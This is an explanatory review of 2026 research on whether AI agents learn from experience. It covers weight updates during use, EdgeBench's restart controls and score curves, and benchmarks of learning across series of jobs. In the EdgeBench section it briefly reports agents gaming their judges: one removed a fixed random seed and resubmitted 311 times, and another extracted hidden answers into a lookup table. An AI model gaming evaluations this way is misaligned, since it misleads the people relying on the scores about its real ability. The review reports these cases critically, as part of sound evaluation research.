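*W* is the set of weights that may change, $\ell_i$ is the average prediction error on the *i*th chunk, and $\eta$ is the step size. Only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network change, and a second set of weights beside them stays frozen to protect what the model knew before. Earlier training prepares the model for these updates by rewarding starting weights that perform well after the updates rather than before them.

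With 128,000 tokens of text, a model with 3 billion weights predicted the next token slightly better than a standard model and processed the text 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling details, retrieving a passkey hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, against 99% for the standard model. An invoice agent with this kind of memory might learn a supplier's habits but lose the invoice number. These experiments also would not satisfy the duration condition, because the model starts each new text from the same initial weights. The changing weights here work much like a context window, so a change in the weights does not by itself show lasting improvement.

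### MetaClaw: rules at once, training while the user is away

These experiments all used prepared material: trivia, expert examples, programming problems, passages with questions attached, and books. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting closer to a job, in which an agent updates both its notes and its weights as it works through a series of simulated office days.

The agent's notes change first. When failures accumulate, a language model turns them into short rules, such as "back up a file before changing it." The agent retrieves the relevant rules for later tasks, so a new rule takes effect immediately.

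Weight training happens more slowly. A separate model scores the steps of the agent's runs, and a cloud service uses the scores to train a LoRA add-on. Because loading new weights briefly interrupts the agent, training waits until the user is probably away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. The system also discards runs from before the latest rules, because training on them would penalize the model for mistakes that a new rule had already fixed.

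The test had 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Part I had 346 questions over 30 days, and the tasks got harder over time. Part II had 588 questions over 14 days and added five unstated office rules, about things like date formats and file names, which the agent had to infer from feedback. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required the agent to produce a file that passed every automatic check. The "files" columns below give the percentage of file questions the agent passed.

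| Model and version | Part I accuracy | Part I files | Part II accuracy | Part II files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no learning | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no learning | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and weight training | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |

In Part I, rules alone did not raise the share of Kimi's files that passed, but adding weight training raised it from 2.0% to 16.5%. On day 18, for example, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. With a rule, it got the time format right but still left out the list of changes. After weight training, it filled in all four fields. Rules could be enough in simpler cases. On day 19, for example, GPT-5.2 passed a task by following a backup rule it had acquired on day 2.

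In Part I, all five versions got worse late in the run. Accuracy often exceeded 50% in the first ten days, but most versions were below 30% in the last six. The tasks were designed to get harder, and the version without learning got worse too, so the decline does not show that the agent forgot what it had learned. Learning helped most between days 11 and 22, and by the end all five versions were doing similarly badly. As with the notes on AppWorld, experience helped most with tasks of medium difficulty. In Part II, by contrast, the fully trained version passed about 9% of its file checks on the first four days and all of them on days 12 and 14.

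This is the best evidence here that weight training can add something to notes during a job, but the job was artificial. Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks and warn that gains of this size may not carry over to real use. The agent got clear feedback after each question, and in Part II the feedback could spell out the rule it had broken, which an accountant would rarely do for every invoice. The researchers trained the weights of only one model, and always together with rules, so we can't tell what weight training would do alone. Kimi's multiple-choice accuracy fell slightly after training. Even with everything it had learned, Kimi only about matched an unmodified GPT-5.2 on Part I and stayed behind it on Part II, so the user could have done as well by switching models.

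In a separate test without weight training, rules drawn from an automated research system's failed runs cut the share of stages it had to retry from 10.5% to 7.9%.

### Sutton and Javed's "big world" argument

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder, think that learning after release is necessary however good the initial training is. They base this on the big world hypothesis, which Javed set out at a 2023 seminar. According to a summary of the seminar by Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best possible way to act.

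In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton argues roughly that no single mind can hold an accurate model of the whole world, because the world contains many other minds. Any agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves to another part, or that part changes, it has to learn again. He argues that more training before release doesn't remove this need, because the people who prepare the data can't foresee every situation. He also rejects simulated data as a solution, because a simulator is far simpler than the world it copies.

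In principle, no model is large enough to cover everything that matters. *The World Is Bigger!*, a formal treatment of the hypothesis, studies agents that are part of their environment and finds that this constrains them whatever their capacity. But how much an agent needs to learn in practice depends on its job. An invoice agent with 40 steady suppliers works in a small part of the world, and a good model with a complete file on each supplier might cover nearly all of it.

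A harder objection is that an agent can adapt without changing its weights. If a supplier starts printing order numbers in the footer, the agent can adapt by writing itself a note. Javed accepts that some learning can be stored in the context, but thinks that agents also need to revise what is deeply built in. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and then take two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet. No written note could replace that skill. It is an open question whether office work requires many such skills, and the big world argument doesn't settle it.

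Javed and Sutton also explain why companies don't already train on each user's work. An update from a single example damages the model's other knowledge, so a company such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first pools data from many users. They propose giving every weight its own step size, which the system learns, so that most weights would barely move, as $w_a$ should have done in the toy model. Their method also keeps adding randomly set units to the network so that the model can keep forming new concepts. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with such methods. But Javed says the method requires training a new foundation model from scratch, and in the interview they describe this as work for the next couple of years.

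### What weight updates add to notes, and what they cost

Weights can store experience in compressed form, without using space in the context window or relying on a search. Test-time training shows how far this compression can go, and that exact details are lost first. Details such as supplier names and contract terms therefore belong in notes, even if the agent also trains its weights.

The evidence on generalisation is less clear. Self-distillation did much better than ordinary training on indirect questions about new facts, but giving the model the right article did slightly better than self-distillation. The main advantage of storing facts in the weights is therefore that nobody has to find the article. The case for changing the weights is stronger for tacit skills, which a model can't perform reliably just from reading a rule that describes them. Kimi's log entry fits this description,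 but it is one case from a simulation, and a stronger model might have followed the same rule without any training.

The drawbacks depend on whose experience goes into the weights. If a vendor trains one shared model on every customer's invoices, one company's habits can affect another's payments, and the model may memorise confidential details and reproduce them elsewhere. Giving each customer a separate LoRA add-on avoids most of this mixing, but the vendor then has thousands of slightly different models to test, and must retrain every add-on when the underlying model changes. Each customer also supplies only a small amount of narrow data, a situation Lin and colleagues single out as especially prone to forgetting.

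Mistakes are harder to repair in weights than in notes. You can delete a bad rule from a playbook, but fixing an agent that has stopped flagging foreign-currency errors usually means going back to an earlier set of weights and losing every useful lesson since. The vendor has the same problem when a customer asks it to delete the customer's data. So the vendor needs to keep old versions and record which jobs went into each update.

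When both notes and weights have changed, switching off only the notes gives a misleading answer, because the trained weights may now depend on them. An investigator should run the same invoices with the original weights and with the new weights, each with and without the notes.

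## Telling learning apart from repeated attempts

An agent's score can climb for hours on a single task, even with fixed weights and no earlier jobs to draw on. Researchers usually plot the best score so far, because a failed attempt does no harm if the agent has kept a better one. But a best-so-far score can't fall, so it will rise through luck alone. For example, the highest number you've rolled on a die averages 3.5 after one roll and about 5.6 after six.

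Agents can exploit this. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed, which made its results vary more, and then submitted its work 311 times. Its best score was 1,501, and its average was 484.

### The restart control

To rule out luck, a tester can spend the same amount of time on fresh starts and compare. Suppose that one attempt succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that six independent attempts include at least one success is

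$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^6 \approx 0.74$$

So an agent that goes from 20% to 74% over six tries has shown no learning. It would have to beat 74%. (The stateless control applies the same idea across different tasks.)

EdgeBench, which ByteDance's Seed research group published in July 2026, includes such a test. The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics, and 8 games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. On the tasks with a record of human effort, experts needed 57 hours on average.

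The agent can run tests and simulations in its own workspace without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis, but it must wait between submissions. The system also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on each task. The average best-so-far scores, out of 100, were:

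| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

The restart test ran Opus 4.8 on 17 of the tasks, either for 12 continuous hours or in six separate two-hour attempts. The agent kept nothing between the separate attempts, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement.

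It is less clear what the 6.9 points measure. A restart wipes the agent's files as well as its memory of what it has tried. Some EdgeBench software tasks take thousands of lines of changes, and an agent that has to restart every two hours might never finish one, even if a longer run would have taught it nothing. The length of the attempts matters too. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) compared two models on the same seven tasks with a limit of 30 calls. Restarting after 16 to 20 calls slightly helped the model that tended to finish early, but the other did best when it could use all 30. Two hours may suit some of the 17 tasks much better than others.

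In another respect, the test favors restarts, because the hidden judge picks the best of the six attempts. Without that judge, a user would have to choose among them. *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a consistent gap between the best of several parallel attempts and the one the agent itself chose.

### What a long run carries forward

A cleaner experiment would keep the agent's unfinished work and erase only its lessons. Zhu and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but they tested a similar setup called the Ralph loop. At least every two hours, the harness starts a new agent with an empty context window on the same files, including a progress file that holds notes and the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 this way and 42.6 in a normal continuing session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Results on individual tasks varied a lot, with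 GPT-5.5 rising from 38.5 to 62.2 on one and falling from 72.4 to 52.6 on another. Clearing the context window didn't lower scores on average, so files can apparently preserve most of what an agent needs for a long run. But because each new agent gets both the notes and the unfinished work, the experiment can't separate their effects.

A larger context window still helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a window of a million tokens led the same model with 200,000 tokens by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. If the larger window helped mainly by holding more accumulated experience, we would expect the lead to grow during the run. It shrank slightly, which suggests that the extra room mostly helped the agent with whatever it was working on at the time.

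In one case, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw detector data. It made 224 submissions over 12 hours. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but that score still rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

The agent first built a crude program that the judge could score. When general fixes stopped working, it split the problem into parts, such as lining up the signals from the two detectors. Around the fourth hour, the judge's feedback showed that the weakest important component was the motion of the two black holes. The agent kept the rest of its program and adjusted the masses in its model, which raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0. The component counts for 30% of the total score, so its gain accounts for the whole 7.4-point jump in that period. In the last hours, the agent repaired the waveform from one detector.

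This looks like learning, since each step depended on what earlier steps had revealed. But it also involved a lot of trial and error, and the final program remained weak on components that needed a sounder overall method. Spending more time doesn't guarantee such progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no relation between a run's length and its ranking in 85 agent runs on open-ended tasks. In the better runs, agents tended to still be testing new ideas in the second half.

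An agent can also learn something that is useless on new problems. In an early version of a fluid-dynamics task, the judge reported the error on each case. One agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, then put them in a lookup table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used physics scored 0.165. A restart control would not have caught this, because the agent did improve by accumulating experience. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the tasks where they found such tricks.

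### When fresh attempts do as well

The same kind of comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave less encouraging results. On 89 command-line tasks, the agent either revised its harness after each of five rounds or made five independent attempts. When tests could identify a correct attempt, independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks, averaged over three models. The revised harness solved 69.7% on one attempt and 79.0% if a success on any of five counted. Without tests, the revised harness solved 67.4%, slightly less than the original harness's 68.2%.

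*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise finds that, in many settings, much of the gain from revising the harness comes from overfitting or extra computation. But Wang and colleagues found an exception in long games. With equal budgets, revising the harness for each game beat repeated refinement under a fixed harness by 11% on EdgeBench's games and by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules. The model can't know the rules of these games beforehand, so it has more to learn, and the games reward every bit of progress, so it gets more feedback.

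Notes on past failures can even make an agent perform worse. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), Bai, Miao and colleagues gave three small models up to six attempts at each task. After a failure, the agent either tried again from scratch or read notes on what had gone wrong. The first attempt was the same in every condition. Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a short reflection after each failure, raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate on an online-shopping test from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%. An adapted version of ACE, the playbook method, improved results in five of six settings and worsened them in the sixth.

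A failure rarely has only one possible explanation. In one shopping task, the agent's reflection misled it on all six attempts, while the agent without notes picked a different product and succeeded on its second. Bai and colleagues then had the model divide its remaining attempts between following its lessons and trying something else. This beat plain retrying in all six settings, although two of the gains were small enough that they could be due to chance.

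### The curve

Individual EdgeBench tasks produce ragged charts, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the scores follow a smooth curve called a log-sigmoid:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time the agent has spent on the task and *S* is its average best score so far. $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling. β sets how sharply progress is concentrated around $t_{\text{mid}}$.

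Take a ceiling of 60 points and a midpoint of one hour. The curve then gives these scores:

| | 1 hour | 12 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 30.0 | 46.6 | 53.7 |
| β = 1 | 30.0 | 55.4 | 59.2 |

With β = 0.5, the agent gains nearly 17 points between hours 1 and 12, but only 7 between hours 12 and 72. These numbers are realistic. The fit for GPT-5.5 has a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 0.9 hours and a β of 0.53, and the fit for Opus 4.8 has a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93.

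The ceilings shouldn't be taken literally. GLM-5.1 has the highest of the three, at 63, even though it was far behind the other two models at 12 hours. If its fitted curve held, it would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 15 days of continuous work, but nobody has run either model for that long. The curve predicts well over shorter periods. Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and forecast the rest to within a point. It also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18.

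In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) have since fitted the same formula to 784 runs of their own model on 49 of the 51 tasks that ByteDance has released. Their single agent reached half its ceiling in about 0.3 hours and finished at 18.5 points, so a weaker model can improve quickly and still level off at a low score. They didn't report a comparison with other curves. The released tasks are also a lopsided sample, with all 8 games and 14 of the 19 optimisation tasks but only 4 of the 39 in science and machine learning, according to the project page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026).

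### Why the average might take this shape

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by picturing each task as a network of small score units, such as passing a test or proving a lemma. Only a few units start unlocked. Unlocking one makes the units linked to it easier to unlock, just as getting a program to run makes it possible to debug it. Progress therefore happens at the frontier between unlocked and locked units.

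Let *x* be the unlocked share of the attainable score. If influence spreads evenly through the network, the amount that crosses the frontier is proportional to the unlocked share times the locked share:

$$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta\, x(1 - x)$$

Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again at the end because little is left. The rate is 0.25β at *x* = 0.5, compared with 0.09β at *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.9. Solving the equation gives the fitted curve.

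The equation uses the logarithm of time because the theory assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. If every level takes three times as much searching as the last, an agent working at a steady pace will clear a new level roughly each time its total hours triple.

The derivation also assumes that the network has no serious bottlenecks, such as one lemma on which everything else depends, and that large, all-or-nothing pieces of score don't dominate the average. Finally, it assumes that the tasks reach their midpoints at similar times and progress at similar speeds, since otherwise the average would blend different curves. This last assumption looks doubtful for a benchmark that mixes games with theorem proving, and the averages for the six task families differ visibly. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the theory is one possible explanation for the curve.

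Three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390. One is the curve expected if score units vary in difficulty and the agent clears each one after enough time, without earlier successes helping with later ones. Another is a generalised form of the curve for repeated independent attempts. Zhu and colleagues accept that the data can't separate the leading candidates and prefer the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it. Its close fit is therefore not further evidence of learning, and the case for learning still depends on the restart test.

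### Doubling every three months

The most widely repeated finding from EdgeBench is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. To measure learning speed, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100. They counted the points each agent gained in the two hours after its first attempt, and compared models released between September 2025 and May 2026. The gain grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.5, which were released 221 days apart. The three-month figure comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date.

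Press reports have been unclear about what is doubling. TechNews' *資料枯竭危機有解？* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, describes learning speed as doubling every three months after long interaction with real-world environments. No agent in the study worked for three months. The trend compares successive models, whereas the claim under test is about improvement without a new model.

The measure is a reasonable attempt to separate learning from prior knowledge, and newer models did turn a larger share of their submissions into improvements. But similar first attempts don't guarantee similar knowledge. A stronger model may fix a bad first draft faster because it is a better programmer, without making better use of experience. A restart control for every model would help tell these two explanations apart, but Zhu and colleagues ran one only for Opus 4.8. The trend is also based on a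 handful of leading models over eight months, and it can't continue for long on these tasks because no agent can gain more than about 93 points.

### Implications for a threshold

If "threshold" means a jump in a measured curve, EdgeBench offers little evidence of one. The average across tasks is smooth, but it would be smooth even if every task had a sudden breakthrough, as long as the breakthroughs came at different times. Single tasks do show jumps, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs one of those tasks done. But these jumps don't mark a general change in what agents can do, since performance on the next task may stay flat for 12 hours.

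After the midpoint of the curves, each additional hour raises the score by less, so they don't show improvement compounding without limit either. METR (2026) also draws agents' score curves as flattening sooner than people's. It considers this accurate for most tasks today but says it could change.

The results are more relevant to whether some work requires experience, but they don't show that it does. In the restart test, six short attempts were a poor substitute for one long one. But a better model needed much less time. GPT-5.4 took 12 hours to reach 39.3 points, while Opus 4.8, released 12 weeks later, reached 39.0 in two hours. Service interruptions may have held GPT-5.4 back in the later hours.

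All of this learning also takes place within one task. The weights stay frozen, and Zhu and colleagues describe the mechanism as in-context learning aided by files. The experiment ends with the task, so it can't show whether the agent that reconstructed one gravitational wave would do better on a second. The agent also had a judge that would score its work hundreds of times, whereas an invoice agent gets one attempt at each payment and may not hear for weeks whether it was right.

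## Testing whether one job helps with the next

To find out whether experience carries over to new problems, a tester has to give the agent a series of different jobs and check whether the early ones help with the later ones. Research groups published at least seven such tests in 2026. Their results are hard to compare, partly because some tests measure learning and others mainly measure how hard the later jobs are.

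### Designing the series

The jobs need something in common that the agent can discover. If an agent fixes a bug in a spreadsheet program and then answers a question about contract law, fixing the bug shouldn't help with the contract question, so a flat score wouldn't show whether the agent can learn. The shared structure must also be absent from the model's training. Otherwise a stronger model will do well from the first job on, and the tester can't distinguish what it already knew from what it learned on the jobs. Early jobs have to reveal the structure through results or error messages, and the first scores have to leave room to improve.

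*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) requires all of this of every task, and two or three experts in the field review each one. The paper points out that stringing together questions from existing benchmarks can't produce such a test, because their makers chose questions that don't depend on each other.

In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews, with up to 15 trial queries for each. The tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments, and nobody tells the agent this. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers which table holds the electronics reviews, and how that table marks verified purchases, can count those purchases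 with one query.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics get a new price column, while the old one remains with outdated prices. One table gets the suffix "legacy" and loses some rows. This is concept drift, a change in the environment that makes some past lessons wrong. An agent that relies on its notes and queries the old price column will get a plausible but wrong number and no error message. Without drift, the test would reward an agent for memorising everything and never checking it.

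### Gain and normalised gain

For each job *t*, the gain is the agent's score with experience minus the stateless control's score:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most that the agent could have gained:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

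Normalised gain is the improvement with experience divided by the largest improvement possible. In the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.2 out of 40 without experience and 22.1 with it. It gained 13.9 points out of a possible 31.8, a normalised gain of about 44%.

This ratio, which comes from research on physics teaching, doesn't show how good the agent is. An agent that goes from 80 to 85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, as does one that goes from 0 to 25, but only the first should handle a company's payments. The scores therefore matter too. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, for example, ranked sixth of 12 systems by gain but tenth by score.

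A control run that scores low by chance can also make an agent look like a good learner. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without. In their coding task, GPT-5.4's control scores ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, depending on which memory system it was the control for. Mem0 gained 3.0 points over its control score of 8.1, while ACE gained 1.6 over its control score of 10.0, even though ACE ended with the higher score. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) avoids most of this problem by comparing every method on a given model and task with the same average of five control runs.

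### Results from Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has five tasks besides the database. Agents fix 19 bugs in two Python projects, map the channels of a radio band from 90 scans, make 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer, estimate survival with a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data, and play 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. Plain in-context learning (ICL) keeps the agent's whole history in the context window. The alternatives include a notepad, Mem0's stored facts and ACE's playbook. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, now lists somewhat different figures for the same systems.

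| System | Model | Normalised gain, paper (%) | Normalised gain, leaderboard (%) | Cost of a full run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ICL | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 18 |
| Plain ICL | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 18 |
| Plain ICL | Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Plain ICL | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 15.5 | 8 |
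| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 8.1 | 13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 14 |
| Plain ICL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | 15 |

A safer reading of the results from Asawa and colleagues is that no memory system clearly improved on plain ICL, which keeps the whole conversation. They conclude that plain ICL outperforms dedicated memory systems. Plain ICL does have the highest gain in the paper, and ACE did badly despite costing the most. But on GPT-5.4, Mem0 ties with plain ICL in the paper and leads it on the leaderboard, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad comes out ahead. The uncertainty is also large, about 9 points either way for plain ICL on GPT-5.4.

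Nearly half of the winning 25.4% average comes from sales forecasting. The published totals for each task give a normalised gain of about 71% there, compared with 25% in the database task, 24% in radio mapping, 23% in coding, 7% in the survival task and 3% in poker. In the sales task, the retailer discards its old records, and the agent receives only one store's figures for the past year. An agent with experience still has the earlier years, while the control has never seen them. Radio mapping is similar, because the scoring counts transmitters that are silent during the current scan. Carrying data forward is useful, but a company could give the control the same advantage by keeping its old files.

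Experience could also make performance much worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) at poker without experience, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

The highest gains also don't show that learning lasts beyond a session, because plain ICL keeps the history in context throughout a task, and Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each work in one continuous conversation.

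### Stability and plasticity

Asawa and colleagues express normalised gain as the sum of stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain from the first job in each new phase of a task, such as the first question after the database changes, when the agent can use only lessons from earlier phases. Plasticity is the gain from the remaining jobs, when the agent can also use feedback from the new phase.

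Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Plain ICL and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and plain ICL with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same kind of job. These measurements are rough because the phases rarely change. The database changes only once, so stability in that task depends on question 1, when the agent has no experience, and question 21.

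The agent clearly failed to maintain stability in the sales task. After a score of 0.945, it concluded that it had forecast too many king beds for New York and flattened its forecast to about 230 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had forecast too few and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The underlying growth rates never changed, so the agent should have refined one estimate instead of reacting to the latest result.

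An agent made the opposite mistake in the survival task, where each study measures only some of the relevant traits, so the agent has to combine studies. By the fifteenth of 20 studies, it had seen the missing traits in earlier data, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply and submitted the same estimates for all 28. No system did well on this task, although the experts had judged it learnable.

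Each series in the benchmark has 12 to 120 jobs, far fewer than an invoice agent might handle in a week, and none of the systems tested updates its weights. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, although Snorkel AI's other leaderboards included GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5. The 25% result therefore applies to models from early 2026, and current models may do much better or worse.

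The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues shares the abbreviation "CL-bench" with a separate test by Dou and colleagues, which measures how well models learn from material supplied in their context. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confuses the two, describing Asawa's benchmark but crediting it to Dou's team.

### Resetting the agent between jobs

Guan and colleagues' own benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. In the sequential run, the agent receives feedback after each task and can write or revise skills for later ones. In the independent run, which is the control, the harness wipes the agent's history and skills before every task.

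The sequential run did better in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field when counting only tasks with valid answers in both runs, and in 13 when counting every task. Opus 4.7's average rose from 42.2 to 63.1 out of 100 in healthcare but fell slightly in mathematics, from 66.0 to 65.2.

The written skills seem to have added little to this improvement. Across two models and three fields, the average score was 46.5 in independent runs, 56.8 when the agent maintained a skill library, and 56.9 when it just kept its history and feedback. Skills did help with repeatable procedures and strict output formats. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, but exact matching can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. The agent may have improved partly by learning which format the grader accepted, which an employer might also value but which isn't medical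 skill.

Test results also depend on how the jobs relate to each other. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series in which later jobs deliberately reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows with ordinary series in which such reuse isn't guaranteed. The ordinary series barely distinguished one memory design from another. On these series and on held-out tests, memory often produced little gain and sometimes lowered performance. In one ordinary series of simulated science tasks, the plain agent ReAct succeeded 64.4% of the time and three memory systems 66.7%, 59.3% and 58.9%, according to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*. The system at 58.9% reached 67.8% on another measure of success, so the ranking depends on which measure is used.

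An average gain can hide losses like these. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) looks for them using 76 coding tasks that an agent without memory solved in all three runs. A manual check of five memory systems on those tasks found 115 failed attempts in which something from memory had visibly influenced the bad decision. Agents tended to apply an old fix without checking that it suited the current code, and some kept following it after evidence contradicted it.

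### Faster starts, similar finishes

Experience might make an agent faster without improving its final work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested for these effects separately by giving agents series of three to five related research tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data, with a 30-minute limit on each task. One copy of the agent kept its session and files from task to task, while the control started each task without them.

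They measured the final result and how early good solutions appeared. For speed, they averaged the agent's best score so far across the 30 minutes, counting the score as zero until the first valid solution. Both gains below are in points out of 100.

| Model | Final score without experience | Gain in final score | Gain in speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
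| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better ones. Agents with experience led the control by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. The two strongest models' final scores did not improve, perhaps because they could already work out a good method within half an hour.

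Most of the speed gain came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. With experience, Kimi K3 submitted its first one 9.2 minutes earlier. At a score of around 70, having a solution for nine more of the 30 minutes adds about 21 points, roughly its entire speed gain. When Qin and colleagues corrected for the time and quality of the first solution, the advantage of experience disappeared for every agent. An earlier solution is still useful when time is short or computing is expensive, but these agents didn't get better at improving a solution once they had one.

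Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the notes mattered, since any extra text might prompt an agent to work differently. In a series of energy forecasting tasks, each agent started a fresh session with lessons from earlier tasks in the series, lessons from an unrelated series, or none. Compared with unrelated lessons, relevant ones improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points for three of four models, but worsened the speed measure for the same three. The effects on final results were small or negative. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the figures could easily change with more runs.

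*Agentic Computational Algebra* (2026) reports a similar plateau in longer use. Memory reduced the total work needed to solve a stream of equations, because agents could reuse a helpful way of rewriting them. But the agents settled on a partial shortcut and remained much slower than a solver that used the full structure of the problem.

### Games nobody has seen before

Testing agents on new games avoids the problem that a model may already know the task. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with strange hidden rules. In one, the player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. Agents play each game five or ten times. Ten games stay the same from one play to the next, and the other ten change their characters, objects or layout but keep the same hidden rule. The changing games are a better test of transfer because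 an agent can't win just by repeating moves that worked before.

The comparison of 11 models has no stateless control. It measures improvement as the average score in the late games minus the average in the early ones, and the gains range from 9 to 25 points on a 100-point scale. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most.

A separate comparison of memory methods does include a control, an agent that forgets each game before the next. With Kimi K3, the control averaged 31.9 and an agent that kept complete records of past games averaged 48.0. With Opus 5, the control averaged 36.6, complete records averaged 48.2, and a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between games averaged 51.3. These are substantial gains in games whose rules the models could not have known. The Opus 5 control's score fell by 5.1 points from early to late games, though it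 had no memory that could have caused the decline, so changes of a few points in the comparison of models may mean little.

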